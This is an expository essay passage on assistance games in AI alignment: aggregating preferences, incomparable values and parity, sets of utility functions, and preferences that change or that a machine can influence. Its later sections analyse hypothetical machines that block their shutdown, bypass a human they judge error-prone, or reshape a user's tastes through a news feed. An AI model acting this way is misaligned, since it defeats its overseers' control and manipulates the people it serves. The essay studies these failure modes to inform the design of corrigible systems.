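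The assumptions are also hard to satisfy all at once for one person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper on assistance games, discussed this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If θ represents Ana's welfare in a moral philosopher's sense, it may well stay fixed, but its connection to her behaviour could be very complicated, and she may not know it herself. If θ represents how she feels from day to day, her behaviour is better evidence of it, but it changes. He said of the model, "Like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful."

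### Adding up two people

Limiting the game to one human avoids a problem that observation can't solve. Suppose a machine can buy one thing for the office that Ana and Ben share. Ana values a coffee maker at 1 and a fan at 0, while Ben values the coffee maker at 0 and the fan at 0.8. A machine that maximises the sum of their values will buy the coffee maker, because Ana's 1 is more than Ben's 0.8.

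If we double Ben's numbers, his preferences stay the same, because they never fixed a unit, but the fan is now worth 1.6, so the machine buys it. Watching Ben couldn't show which numbers are right, because the doubled numbers with half the β would predict the same behaviour. A brain scan might one day show how much each of them enjoys things, but somebody would still have to decide that the machine should add up enjoyment.

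*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that act for several people. One of its games assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total over all the options. For Ana and Ben, this scales the fan up to 1 for Ben, so the fan ties with the coffee maker. Suppose we add a kettle, worth 0.3 to each of them on the original scale. Ana's total is now 1.3 and Ben's is 1.1. After dividing by these totals, the coffee maker scores 0.77, the fan 0.73 and the kettle 0.50. The kettle comes last, but adding it breaks the tie in Ana's favour.

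The designer could instead maximise the payoff of whoever does worst. The machine would then buy the kettle, because each of the other options leaves somebody with nothing. Fickinger and colleagues mention both the sum and this egalitarian rule as possible goals. Ana's and Ben's preferences don't determine which to use.

Adding a second person can also make people less honest. When Ana is the only human, she and the machine have the same payoff, so she has no reason to mislead it. If the kettle is an option, Ben can gain by pretending not to want it. His total then comes entirely from the fan, which scores 1 against 0.77 for the coffee maker, so the machine buys the fan.

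Fickinger and colleagues used a classic theorem about voting to show how general this is. If people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the machine does afterwards, any deterministic method that gives everyone a dominant strategy (a best way to act whatever the others do) must either limit the machine to two possible courses of action or let one person choose. In a simulation on a small grid, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person's tastes overlapped with theirs, but by misleading the machine when the other person wanted something entirely different.

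The researchers found that lying becomes less attractive when demonstrations have real consequences, because someone who demonstrates an option she dislikes has to put up with it. This wouldn't stop Ben from lying, because he can hide his liking for the kettle just by continuing to choose the fan, which he prefers anyway.

### Does a normative premise remain?

The relocation argument can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that an assistance game contains a normative premise that observations don't supply. The moderate claim is that this premise is open to reasonable dispute and that the game hides it. The strong claim is that the premise is false, because human values don't fit into a utility function. Spizzirri makes the strong claim too and bases it on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure.

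The weak claim is correct, and proponents of assistance games accept it. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, set out three principles for beneficial machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The first principle is normative, and Russell doesn't try to derive it from observations. His reasoning about Ana's coffee would go like this:

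- A machine ought to satisfy people's preferences.
- Ana prefers coffee.
- So, other things being equal, a machine ought to bring her coffee.

Russell's argument starts with an "ought", so it doesn't derive one from an "is" alone. The relocation argument therefore fails if the objection is that he derives values from facts, but he could agree if the point is only that he started with a value.

Hadfield-Menell makes a related concession in the AXRP interview. He imagines a pattern of activity in someone's brain that reliably predicts what she will do. The pattern might be her anticipation of ice cream, which she wants, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop. He says we can't distinguish the two by observation unless we add normative assumptions.

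Kim and colleagues could still ask what facts justify Russell's first principle, but by their own account no facts could justify any ethical principle, including theirs. One of their principles requires an agent's reasons to be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it breaks this principle, since shops would install better security if everybody did so. Observation helps to establish what the shops would do, but not that ethics requires this kind of consistency. Kim and colleagues don't defend that claim themselves and refer readers to the literature on ethics.

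The weak claim therefore doesn't count against assistance games in particular. Any method for deciding what a machine should do needs a normative premise, so critics have to show that this one is flawed.

### Is the premise disputed, and does the game hide it?

Russell's first principle is open to dispute because it gives a machine some reason to help Ben read Ana's private messages if he would like to. A defender can reply that Ana's preferences count as well, and that she minds more than he wants to look. But comparing the strength of their preferences requires a common unit, which somebody has to choose. The reply also gives the wrong kind of reason for refusing to help Ben, because most people would say that he has no right to read the messages however much he wants to.

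The moderate claim also requires the premise to be hidden, but the rule that the machine's score is Ana's reward is not hidden. The original paper presents it openly, as a correction to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The assumption of a real-valued reward is much easier to miss. It usually appears in the definition of the game as a single symbol, ℝ, for the set of possible rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues introduce it in the same line as the number of actions. A reader who would object to the statement "Ana can compare any two outcomes on one scale" may not notice that ℝ implies the same thing.

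Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that AI researchers use "reward" to mean how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, or how useful a state is as a means to something else. This makes the problem worse because researchers can move from one meaning to another without giving a reason.

A survey of 94 papers on value alignment suggests that researchers seldom discuss such assumptions (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*). They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which they call value-laden.

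Smart and colleagues found the papers by starting from four influential works, all about training models on human feedback, so the sample is better evidence about language models than about assistance games. The figures are also uncertain because their own readings varied. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a paper used utility maximisation, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37.

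A paper can also leave values undefined without hiding anything. For example, someone training a model to summarise news articles may not need a theory of value. The moderate claim is most convincing when a paper moves from a narrow task to "human values" in general while keeping the same mathematics. Applied to assistance games, the claim is a fair criticism of the real-valued reward but not of the identical payoffs.

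### The game as an analytical tool

Hadfield-Menell's main defence is that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They let researchers state exactly what they assume about a person and a machine, then work out what follows. On this view, the utility function is an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in a physics problem.

The defence works well for negative results. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes using the game to find the limits of communication. If even the best possible pair of policies leaves the machine unsure about part of what the person wants, the designer knows that the machine needs more interaction or more information before anyone relies on it. If an ideal person with a precise utility function can't get her wishes across, someone with vaguer wishes probably can't either.

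The defence works less well for positive results, because a proof that the machine will serve a person who has a utility function doesn't show how it will treat someone who lacks one. The defence also doesn't cover assistants that developers build on this pattern, such as AssistanceZero. Hadfield-Menell himself says that building current systems as solutions to assistance games wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, although he expects short-term benefits.

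### Can moving a problem be progress?

Even if an assistance game only moves the problem of values, the new problem may be easier. Suppose a designer has to decide whether an office machine should serve coffee or tea. People might argue about which is healthier, cheaper or kinder to farmers. If the machine instead learns what each person prefers, the designer has to defend only the view that people should usually get the drink they prefer, which more people will accept than will agree on one drink.

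*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes some researchers' interest in technical methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, that might avoid the need to specify moral principles directly. The designer of an assistance game still has to specify that preferences count, and whose, but the game can greatly reduce the number of questions the designer has to settle.

Moving a problem can also make it worse, and Hadfield-Menell gives an example in the AXRP interview. A person in a maze could teach a machine her preferences by walking to the squares she likes. She could also ignore the maze and use left and right turns as a binary code to communicate as much as she wanted. But there are endless possible codes, and a machine using a slightly different one might do the opposite of what she asked. He jokes that this turns a preference specification problem into a "preference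 specification specification problem". Walking to the squares she likes conveys less, but it depends only on people doing roughly what they want, and small mistakes tend to have small effects.

His comparison suggests asking of any such move whether people agree more about the new assumption than about the old question, and how badly things go if the assumption is wrong. Assuming a utility function for Ana's drinks does well on both. Almost everybody would let her choose, and the worst result is a cup of tea she didn't want. For her choice between a career and a friendship, people disagree about whether a single scale makes sense, and a machine that used the wrong scale could do her lasting harm.

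### Does everyone trivially have a utility function?

One could reply that if every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, assuming that Ana has one can't be a controversial judgement about her, because the assumption would be true whatever she did.

When Ana's preferences ran in a circle, from water to tea to coffee and back to water, no utility function over the three drinks could fit her choices. But we could describe the outcomes in more detail and treat "tea when she could have had water" as a different outcome from "tea when she could have had coffee". If we then give 1 to whatever she picks from each pair and 0 to whatever she leaves, she always maximises utility. The axioms constrain a person's choices only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice, because otherwise no two choices can conflict.

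However, this utility function can't guide a machine's choices on someone's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits her behavior perfectly, but a machine can't use it to decide what to buy for her next week.

To be useful, the machine has to ignore some differences between outcomes, and the assumption is then no longer trivial. If only the drink matters, circular preferences among drinks contradict it. A defender can make the assumption true but empty by describing outcomes finely enough, or use coarser descriptions that make it informative but possibly false. All working assistance games use coarser descriptions. In the Minecraft experiments, for example, the reward depended on whether each block matched the plan, and not on who placed it or how the person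 felt about it.

Deciding which differences to ignore is partly a matter of fact. If a short list of features predicts Ana's choices well in new situations, that is good evidence that the list is roughly right about her. But the decision can also involve a judgement about what ought to count, as Allais's choices show.

Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Utilities for money alone can't fit both preferences, but utilities that also count regret can. Suppose that getting nothing feels much worse after turning down a certain $2,400. We could then give $2,500 a utility of 1, $2,400 a utility of 0.96, getting nothing without regret a utility of 0, and getting nothing with regret a utility of −1. The certain money is worth 0.96 and the first gamble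 is worth 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.9536, so someone with these utilities takes the certain money. In the second choice, the two gambles are worth 0.33 and 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.3264, so the same person takes the chance of $2,500.

A machine that chooses for Ana has to treat her regret in some way. If it counts the regret as a harm to her, it should take the certain money whenever she will find out what it turned down. If it treats the regret as a mistake she would be better off without, it should take the gamble, which is worth 0.9636 with regret left out. It could also take the gamble and never tell her that she could have had $2,400 for certain. She would then feel no regret even if she lost, and the machine would have done the best it could for her according to her own utility function, but her choices between the gambles don't show whether she would approve.

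## What if some of a person's values cannot be ranked on one scale?

A utility function either ranks or ties any two options. Spizzirri's strong claim is that human values don't allow this, so the machine in an assistance game has to estimate something that doesn't exist. He takes the claim from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy often conflict and have no common measure. As Spizzirri presents this view, there is no right amount of equality to give up for a given amount of liberty, not even one we have yet to discover.

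### No common unit, or no ranking?

Even if Berlin is right, a person could still have a utility function. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if nothing can be said about how they rank. No unit measures the value of both an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but everybody can tell which adds more to a person's life.

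A person whose values share no common unit can still have a utility function, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method constructs a unit from her preferences between lotteries. If Ana could rank every mixture of liberty and equality, and every lottery over such mixtures, in line with their axioms, she would have a utility function even though nobody could weigh liberty against equality in the abstract. Spizzirri therefore needs the stronger premise that Ana can't rank some of the options themselves.

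Joseph Raz defended this stronger premise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He also held that refusing to trade a friend for money is part of what friendship is. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), Chang considers a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. Someone who would refuse any sum may rank the friendship above all of them, so refusing the offer doesn't show that friendship and money can't be ranked. If Chang ranks them this way, her ranking could be complete, but it would violate the continuity axiom, because she wouldn't accept even the smallest chance of losing her friend in return for an extra dollar.

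### A slightly higher salary

A better argument for unrankable options goes back to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and Raz later used it too. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets it out with two careers. Suppose Ana can become a corporate lawyer or a philosopher and, after careful thought, judges that neither career is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. So we add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Ana prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, but she still doesn't think it better than philosophy. The argument has four steps:

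1. Neither law nor philosophy is better than the other.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the raise is not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, law with the raise would be better than philosophy. So they aren't equally good.

No assignment of numbers can fit these judgements. If law and philosophy have different numbers, one of them is better, which contradicts the first step. If they have the same number, the raise puts law ahead, which contradicts the third step. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people make judgements like Ana's.

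Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She argues that they are comparable using the example of Mozart's and Michelangelo's creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a long line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in one respect. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, and such a small difference can never make him incomparable with the next, then he is comparable with Michelangelo too.

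Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is probably vague, which would make the argument for parity resemble the old puzzle in which removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. An assistance game has the same difficulty whoever is right, because its real-valued rewards cannot represent parity or incomparability.

### Fitting one scale to Ana's choices

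Suppose we could offer Ana each pair of jobs 100 times, and she had to choose every time. She takes law over philosophy 50 times and better-paid law over philosophy 50 times. She takes better-paid law over ordinary law 95 times and picks ordinary law by mistake the other five. An observer then fits the noisy-rationality model to these choices, with β set to 1.

The choices are symmetrical, so the best fit puts better-paid law some distance *x* above philosophy and ordinary law the same distance below it. The best fit must also predict the right total for each job. Ana chose better-paid law 50 + 95 = 145 times, so

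100 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) + 100 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) = 145

which gives an *x* of about 0.66. The model therefore predicts that Ana will take better-paid law over philosophy 66% of the time, although she really does so 50% of the time. More data in the same proportions would only make the observer surer of this answer. If he assumes that utility rises evenly with salary, he will also conclude that philosophy is worth exactly $500 more to her than law. A machine acting on that estimate would turn down philosophy for a legal job with a raise of $501.

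This misfit doesn't prove that Ana lacks a utility function, because noisy rationality also assumes that chance affects each option separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention random-utility models, in which chance disturbs the utilities and the person takes whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. These disturbances can be correlated. If law appeals to Ana more on some days than on others, the utilities of both legal jobs rise and fall together. Her mood then hardly affects the choice between them, but it far outweighs the raise when she compares law with philosophy.

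For example, suppose the raise is worth 0.1 and philosophy is halfway between the two legal jobs. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when she compares law with philosophy, but only 0.06 when she compares the legal jobs with each other. This model has a single utility function and predicts she will choose the better-paid legal job over philosophy 52% of the time. An observer would need thousands of choices to tell 52% from 50%.

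A model without a single utility function fits a person's choices about as well as a model with one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon imagine a rational person with two utility functions who has to choose between options she can't rank. She uses a weighted sum of the two functions, but the weights vary from one choice to the next.

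Suppose law scores 3 for income and 1 for interest, philosophy scores 1 for income and 3 for interest, and the raise adds 0.04 to law's income score. Ana's weight on income averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes law over philosophy whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. With the raise, the threshold falls to 0.495, so she takes law 52% of the time. Between the two legal jobs, she always takes the better-paid one because it scores higher under every weighting.

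| Choice | Ana | Noisy rationality | One scale, correlated noise | Two scales, varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law over philosophy | 50% | 34% | 48% | 50% |
| Better-paid law over philosophy | 50% | 66% | 52% | 52% |
| Better-paid law over ordinary law | 95% | 79% | 95% | 100% |

A few random slips would bring the 100% down to 95%. Ana's choices therefore can't show whether she has one shifting preference or no preference until somebody makes her choose. Letting her answer "neither" would give better evidence, if she understands her own mind and reports it honestly.

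### Ignorance or vagueness?

Perhaps one career is better by Ana's own standards and she just can't tell which. Chang replies with an example about taste. Ana might compare a sharp, full-bodied cup of Sumatra coffee with a soothing, fragrant cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to her. She might also judge that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She doesn't seem to be missing any fact about how they taste to her. When Jeff McMahan suggested that someone's memory of the coffee might fade while they drank the tea, Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

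The reply is less convincing for careers, because Ana can't try out both lives. For cases like this, Chang describes a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive grounds for its conclusion and isn't merely uncertain. But the committee could still be wrong, so the example doesn't rule out ignorance.

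If ignorance is the right explanation, Ana does have a utility function, as an assistance game assumes. But the game also assumes that she knows this function from the start, which the explanation contradicts.

John Broome suggested that "better than" is vague in these cases, so the claim that law is the better career is neither true nor false. Suppose we raise the lawyer's salary one dollar at a time, from very low to very high. Philosophy is better at the start and law is better at the end, but it seems absurd that any single dollar could make the difference. Chang uses this to support the small-improvement argument, but it looks very similar to the puzzle about when grains of sand become a heap.

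In later work, Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, and she relies on other arguments to rule vagueness out. One is that we can settle a vague case by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a man counts as bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no serious question remains. But deciding to call law the better career would leave Ana's question as open as before.

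Philosophers still disagree about whether all of a person's values can be ranked on one scale. *How It All Relates* rejects both incomparability and parity and attributes some hard cases to vagueness. But it also concludes that the Collapsing Argument, an influential argument against these rival accounts, fails.

Vagueness wouldn't give the machine a single utility function to find, though. If it is indeterminate whether law is better than philosophy for Ana, it is also indeterminate which of many utility functions is hers.

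### Can Ana be exploited?

A defender of completeness might argue that Ana ought to fill the gaps in her ranking because they could cost her money. Suppose she has an offer of the better-paid legal job. A recruiter proposes to swap it for the philosophy job, and she agrees because she has no preference between them. He then proposes to swap that for the ordinary legal job, and she agrees for the same reason, which leaves her with $1,000 a year less than her first offer.

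This money pump is weaker than the one with water, tea and coffee, where Ana wanted to make every swap. Here she has no objection to either swap but no reason to make it, so she could refuse. She can also protect herself by never accepting an option that she ranks below one she has already given up. Once she has given up better-paid law, for example, she will turn down ordinary law.

The rule makes her choice between philosophy and law depend on what she was offered earlier, which some people would consider a fault. But it prevents the loss without requiring her to rank the two careers.

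To follow the rule on Ana's behalf, a machine must remember which options it has turned down for her, as well as the current state and its belief about θ.

### A set of utility functions

Economists have worked out which parts of expected utility theory hold without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that a person with an incomplete ranking can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference she has. But the function also ranks options she leaves unranked, so nobody could recover her actual preferences from it.

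Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of a person who cannot rank every pair of options, if those preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give the first lottery a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one, she does not rank the two.

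Suppose Ana's set contains one function that gives income a weight of 0.6 and interest 0.4, and another with these weights reversed. On the scores used earlier:

| Job | Income weighted more | Interest weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Better-paid law | 2.224 | 1.816 |
| Philosophy | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Both functions put better-paid law above ordinary law, so Ana prefers the better-paid job. The functions differ on how philosophy compares with each legal job, so she doesn't rank philosophy against either. All four steps of the small-improvement argument now hold without contradiction.

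This differs from a machine's uncertainty about θ. An uncertain machine assigns a probability to each utility function and can average them into a single function that ranks every option. Ana's set has no probabilities because both functions are hers. A machine that assigned each a probability of a half would rank philosophy and ordinary law as equally good, and so would rank law with the raise above philosophy.

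A set of utility functions can rank a law job with a raise above the same job without it, because each function compares the two jobs separately. Joshua Gert instead proposed giving each option a range of values, with one option better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. But if law is worth between 10 and 20, and the raise moves the range to between 10.1 and 20.1, the ranges overlap, so the better-paid job does not count as better. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects Gert's model for breaking basic axioms of comparability.

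### An assistance game with two scales

Benavoli and colleagues build an assistance game in which the human can have several utility functions. In their simulation she has two, and she may choose to keep both options. She keeps an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 over one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because the first is higher on both functions. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is slightly worse than the first on one function and much better on the other, so she keeps both. From 100 such choices, the machine learned how both functions order the options, although the researchers had fixed the number of functions at two in advance.

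They describe two rules for deciding which options to keep. The first drops an option only if another is better on every scale. The second keeps only options that score highest on at least one scale. Suppose Ana can also take a job that combines law and philosophy and scores 2.5 for both income and interest. Law still scores 3 for income and 1 for interest, and philosophy scores 1 and 3. The first rule keeps all three jobs. The second drops the combined job because it doesn't score highest on either scale, although Ana might like it best. If Ana compares only two of these jobs at a time, both rules keep both, so a machine that saw only choices between pairs couldn't learn which rule she uses.

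In the game, the machine has a plan that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to Ana, who then approves or rejects it. When her values fit on a single scale, a machine that is certain of her utility function has no reason to defer if she sometimes makes mistakes. If the plan would raise her utility by 1 and she would approve it 90% of the time, deferring raises it by 0.9 on average and acting raises it by 1.

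Benavoli and colleagues use this result to criticise the common practice of making people choose between two answers from a language model. A person who has to choose between options she can't rank will look error-prone even if she is fully rational. A machine whose estimate has little uncertainty then has a reason to bypass her.

When Ana can leave options unranked, each payoff becomes a list of numbers, one for each scale. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she rejects the plan unless it is better than the status quo. They prove that, if she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every scale.

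This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the plan is worth 3 and 1 to Ana on her two scales, and the status quo is worth 1 and 3. She keeps the status quo if the machine defers and gets the plan if it acts. Each result is better on one scale, so neither dominates, and the dominance rule doesn't require the machine to defer. Benavoli and colleagues say that their results hold when one option is strictly better, and that the machine otherwise takes no action. That extra rule protects Ana here, but it doesn't follow from comparing the payoffs.

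Outside the cases they cover, deferring can even be worse on average on every scale than acting without asking. Suppose the machine considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, the plan is worth 10 on the first scale and 0 on the second, while the status quo is worth 0 and 1. In the other, the plan is worth 0 and 10, and the status quo 1 and 0. Ana would reject the plan either way, because it is never better on both scales. She would then get an average of 0.5 on each scale, compared with 5 if the machine acted without asking.

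### When one value always comes first

Someone who wouldn't end a friendship for any sum of money has what Benavoli and colleagues call non-Archimedean preferences. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of a small quantity will exceed any large one. This person's preferences lack that property because no number of dollars would outweigh the friendship.

They use such preferences to design a machine that shuts down when told to, doesn't interfere with its shutdown button, and otherwise does its job well. Suppose instead that the machine scored everything on one scale, with a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction and 30 for each task it completes. If it had three tasks left, ignoring the instruction would earn it 90, so it would obey. If it had four left, ignoring the instruction would earn it 120, so it would block the shutdown. A larger bonus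 would only increase the number of tasks needed before it disobeyed. An infinite bonus would make the machine useless. Infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 30, so the machine couldn't tell a bad way of doing its job from a good one.

The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The machine gives each option a pair of numbers, the first for obedience and the second for the task, and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. A score of (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 30) beats (1, 5).

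Strict priority causes problems when results are uncertain. If the machine compares expected obedience first, it will choose a 99.9999% chance of obeying over a 99.9998% chance, regardless of the effect on the task. Benavoli and colleagues describe a machine that refuses to drive out for coffee because driving might kill somebody. They think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is relatively clear, but they leave implementation to later work.

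Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority into the machine, because it may not see enough examples to learn it from people's choices. The priority is then the designer's normative assumption, and Ana may not share it if she would sometimes rather have her tasks finished.

### Choosing between unranked options

Spizzirri accepts that representing several values separately is an improvement, but argues that it only postpones the problem. The machine must still pick one of the unranked options when it acts. If it uses a hidden weighting, it treats the values as comparable after all. If it picks arbitrarily, it is no longer following human values. If it asks a person every time, the process is too slow, and each answer is only another fact about what somebody chose.

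The first two objections are too strong. Picking an option once doesn't commit the machine to any weighting. If it picks philosophy for Ana, the choice is consistent with every weighting that gives income less than half the total, but also with a coin toss. A coin toss between unranked options still respects the preferences she has, because the machine never picks ordinary law for her when better-paid law is available. Chang thinks it roughly right that a person may rationally choose either of two options on a par. Tossing a coin is good enough for choosing between a pear and a banana, as long as the machine remembers what it has already given up.

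A career is different, because most people would want to choose their own. Spizzirri is right that Ana's answer is just another fact, but the machine can act on her answer even if it doesn't reveal a ranking. Raz held that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear without making the pear better. On this view, the machine should bring Ana the pear she asks for without concluding that she ranks pears above bananas. Chang objects that if her desire matters to the choice, it should already have counted in the comparison. The machine could avoid this dispute by treating the decision as hers to make. That is also a normative premise, but it doesn't require her to have a utility function.

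Keeping the default is reasonable when waiting does little harm and Ana can easily change her mind, but it favours whatever she already has. If every new job is better than her present one in some respects and worse in others, the machine will turn them all down, and some of the offers won't come again.

None of these answers works well for Spizzirri's example, a content moderation system that must balance free expression against users' safety. The system handles too many posts to ask about each one, and no single person is entitled to decide for everybody. Leaving doubtful posts up by default favours free expression every time, while removing them favours safety. Tossing a coin would sometimes remove one of two identical posts and leave the other, which the people who posted them could reasonably call unfair.

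## What if people do not yet know what they want, or come to want something else?

Ana may be unable to rank two careers because she has tried neither, or she may rank them one way now and the other way in ten years. The original assistance game leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that she knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Recent work, including Lazarski and Fisac's, often keeps at least the first assumption.

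### When she hasn't worked it out

Suppose a machine asks Ana what she really wants, and she says "money". It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If she knows θ and answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, two matching answers raise the machine's confidence from 50% to 99.7%. It should then stop asking and start getting her money.

But Ana may have answered from a rough picture in which she has more money and the rest of her life stays the same. Her preference is clear within that picture, but the picture doesn't cover a life in which she is rich, has nothing to spend the money on and is despised by everyone. When the machine repeats its question, she consults the same picture, so her second answer adds almost no information. A better approach is to describe unusual cases to her in which having money doesn't bring the things she associates with it.

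The machine then has to combine Ana's answers. Perhaps she prefers a promotion when she thinks about her salary, but prefers her present job when she thinks about evenings with friends, and has never weighed the two together. The machine could go by the preference she has more often, the one she feels more strongly, or the one she would stand by after a week's reflection. These methods can give different results. If Ana has no settled view, there is no θ to find until somebody picks a method, and that choice is a normative assumption.

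One option is to let Ana pick the method herself. Spizzirri objects to this kind of proposal because preferences about how to settle conflicts are themselves values and can conflict in the same way. That seems right, but if Ana sees what each method recommends and is happy with one of them, the machine has a better reason to use it than if the designer had chosen alone, although the designer has still decided that her approval counts.

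### Learning by trying things

Some kinds of ignorance are easier to fix. If Ana has never had the café's coffee, she can try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) extends assistance to people who are learning their own tastes this way. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the machine decides which one she gets, and she experiences the reward. The machine observes what she asks for but never how much she enjoys what she gets.

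Suppose Ana knows that she enjoys 60% of the café's teas, but doesn't know that she would enjoy 80% of its coffees. She tries coffee first, and after that always asks for the drink with the better record. If her first coffee is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, she switches to tea. A machine that serves whatever she has requested most often will soon serve her only tea, and she never learns that she would have preferred coffee.

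That machine would have done well if Ana had known her own taste. Chan and colleagues prove that if a person asks for the best option more often than any other, and her requests don't depend on what happened before, the machine's expected total loss stays finite however long it runs. The machine fails with Ana because it treats her requests as if she already knew what she liked, when she is still learning. It can fix this by bringing her a coffee now and then, less and less often, even when she asks for tea. Her record of coffee then becomes accurate, which makes her requests accurate too.

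A person who learns badly alone can be very easy to help. If Ana repeats her order after a good drink and switches after a bad one, she will have tea on a third of mornings forever. But the machine can infer from each order whether she enjoyed the last drink, so in principle it can do as well as the best possible learner who experiences the rewards directly.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated learners that chose among four options over 50 rounds. A machine that correctly modelled the repeat-or-switch learner increased that learner's total reward by 3.75, while one that assumed the learner already knew its tastes reduced it by 1.97. For most of the learners, help based on that mistaken assumption was worse than no help. The learners were simple algorithms, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn quite differently.

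The bandit also keeps θ fixed. Ana doesn't know how much she likes coffee, but there is an answer, and every cup gives her evidence about it. If she spent a year in the better-paid job, she would similarly learn what the work is like. But she wouldn't necessarily learn how to weigh salary against evenings with friends, and the year might change what she wants.

### A taste that the machine can change

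Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change between rounds, but they fix the whole sequence of values before play begins, so the assistant can't influence what the person comes to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows that influence. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell worked on both this paper and the original assistance game.

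Their model is a Markov decision process in which θ changes along with the world. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the machine's action *a* moves the world from state *s* to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Here θ covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, even one that happens while she is in a different frame of mind. Ana can therefore object now to a future in which a machine has manipulated her and she is delighted about it.

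If one policy is best according to every θ she could reach, the machine can follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Suppose a machine runs Ana's news feed and can either leave her taste alone or reshape it. By her present taste, leaving it alone scores 10 a month and reshaping it scores 4. By the taste she would acquire, the reshaping feed scores 15 and the old one scores 2. If the machine judges both options by her present taste, it should leave her taste alone, because 10 is more than 4. If it judges each option by the taste she would end up with under that option, it should reshape her taste, because 15 is more than 10.

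### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for a machine that can change the person it serves. We can apply them to Ana's feed by assuming that reshaping her taste takes a month, that her taste wouldn't change by itself, and that leaving it alone counts as doing nothing.

| Standard | How it judges the feed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By the taste she starts with | Leave alone |
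| Final reward | By the taste she ends with | Reshape |
| Real-time reward | Each month by her taste in that month | Reshape, over three months or more |
| Myopic reward | By her current taste, looking only at the next month | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | By the tastes she would have had without the machine | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | By her taste each month, with no influence on it allowed | Leave alone |
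| Privileged reward | By whichever taste the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every taste must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Leave alone |

Under the real-time standard, reshaping gives Ana 6 fewer points in the first month and 5 more in each later month. Over two months she gets 19 points with reshaping and 20 without it, but over three months she gets 34 with it and 30 without it. A machine that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to change her.

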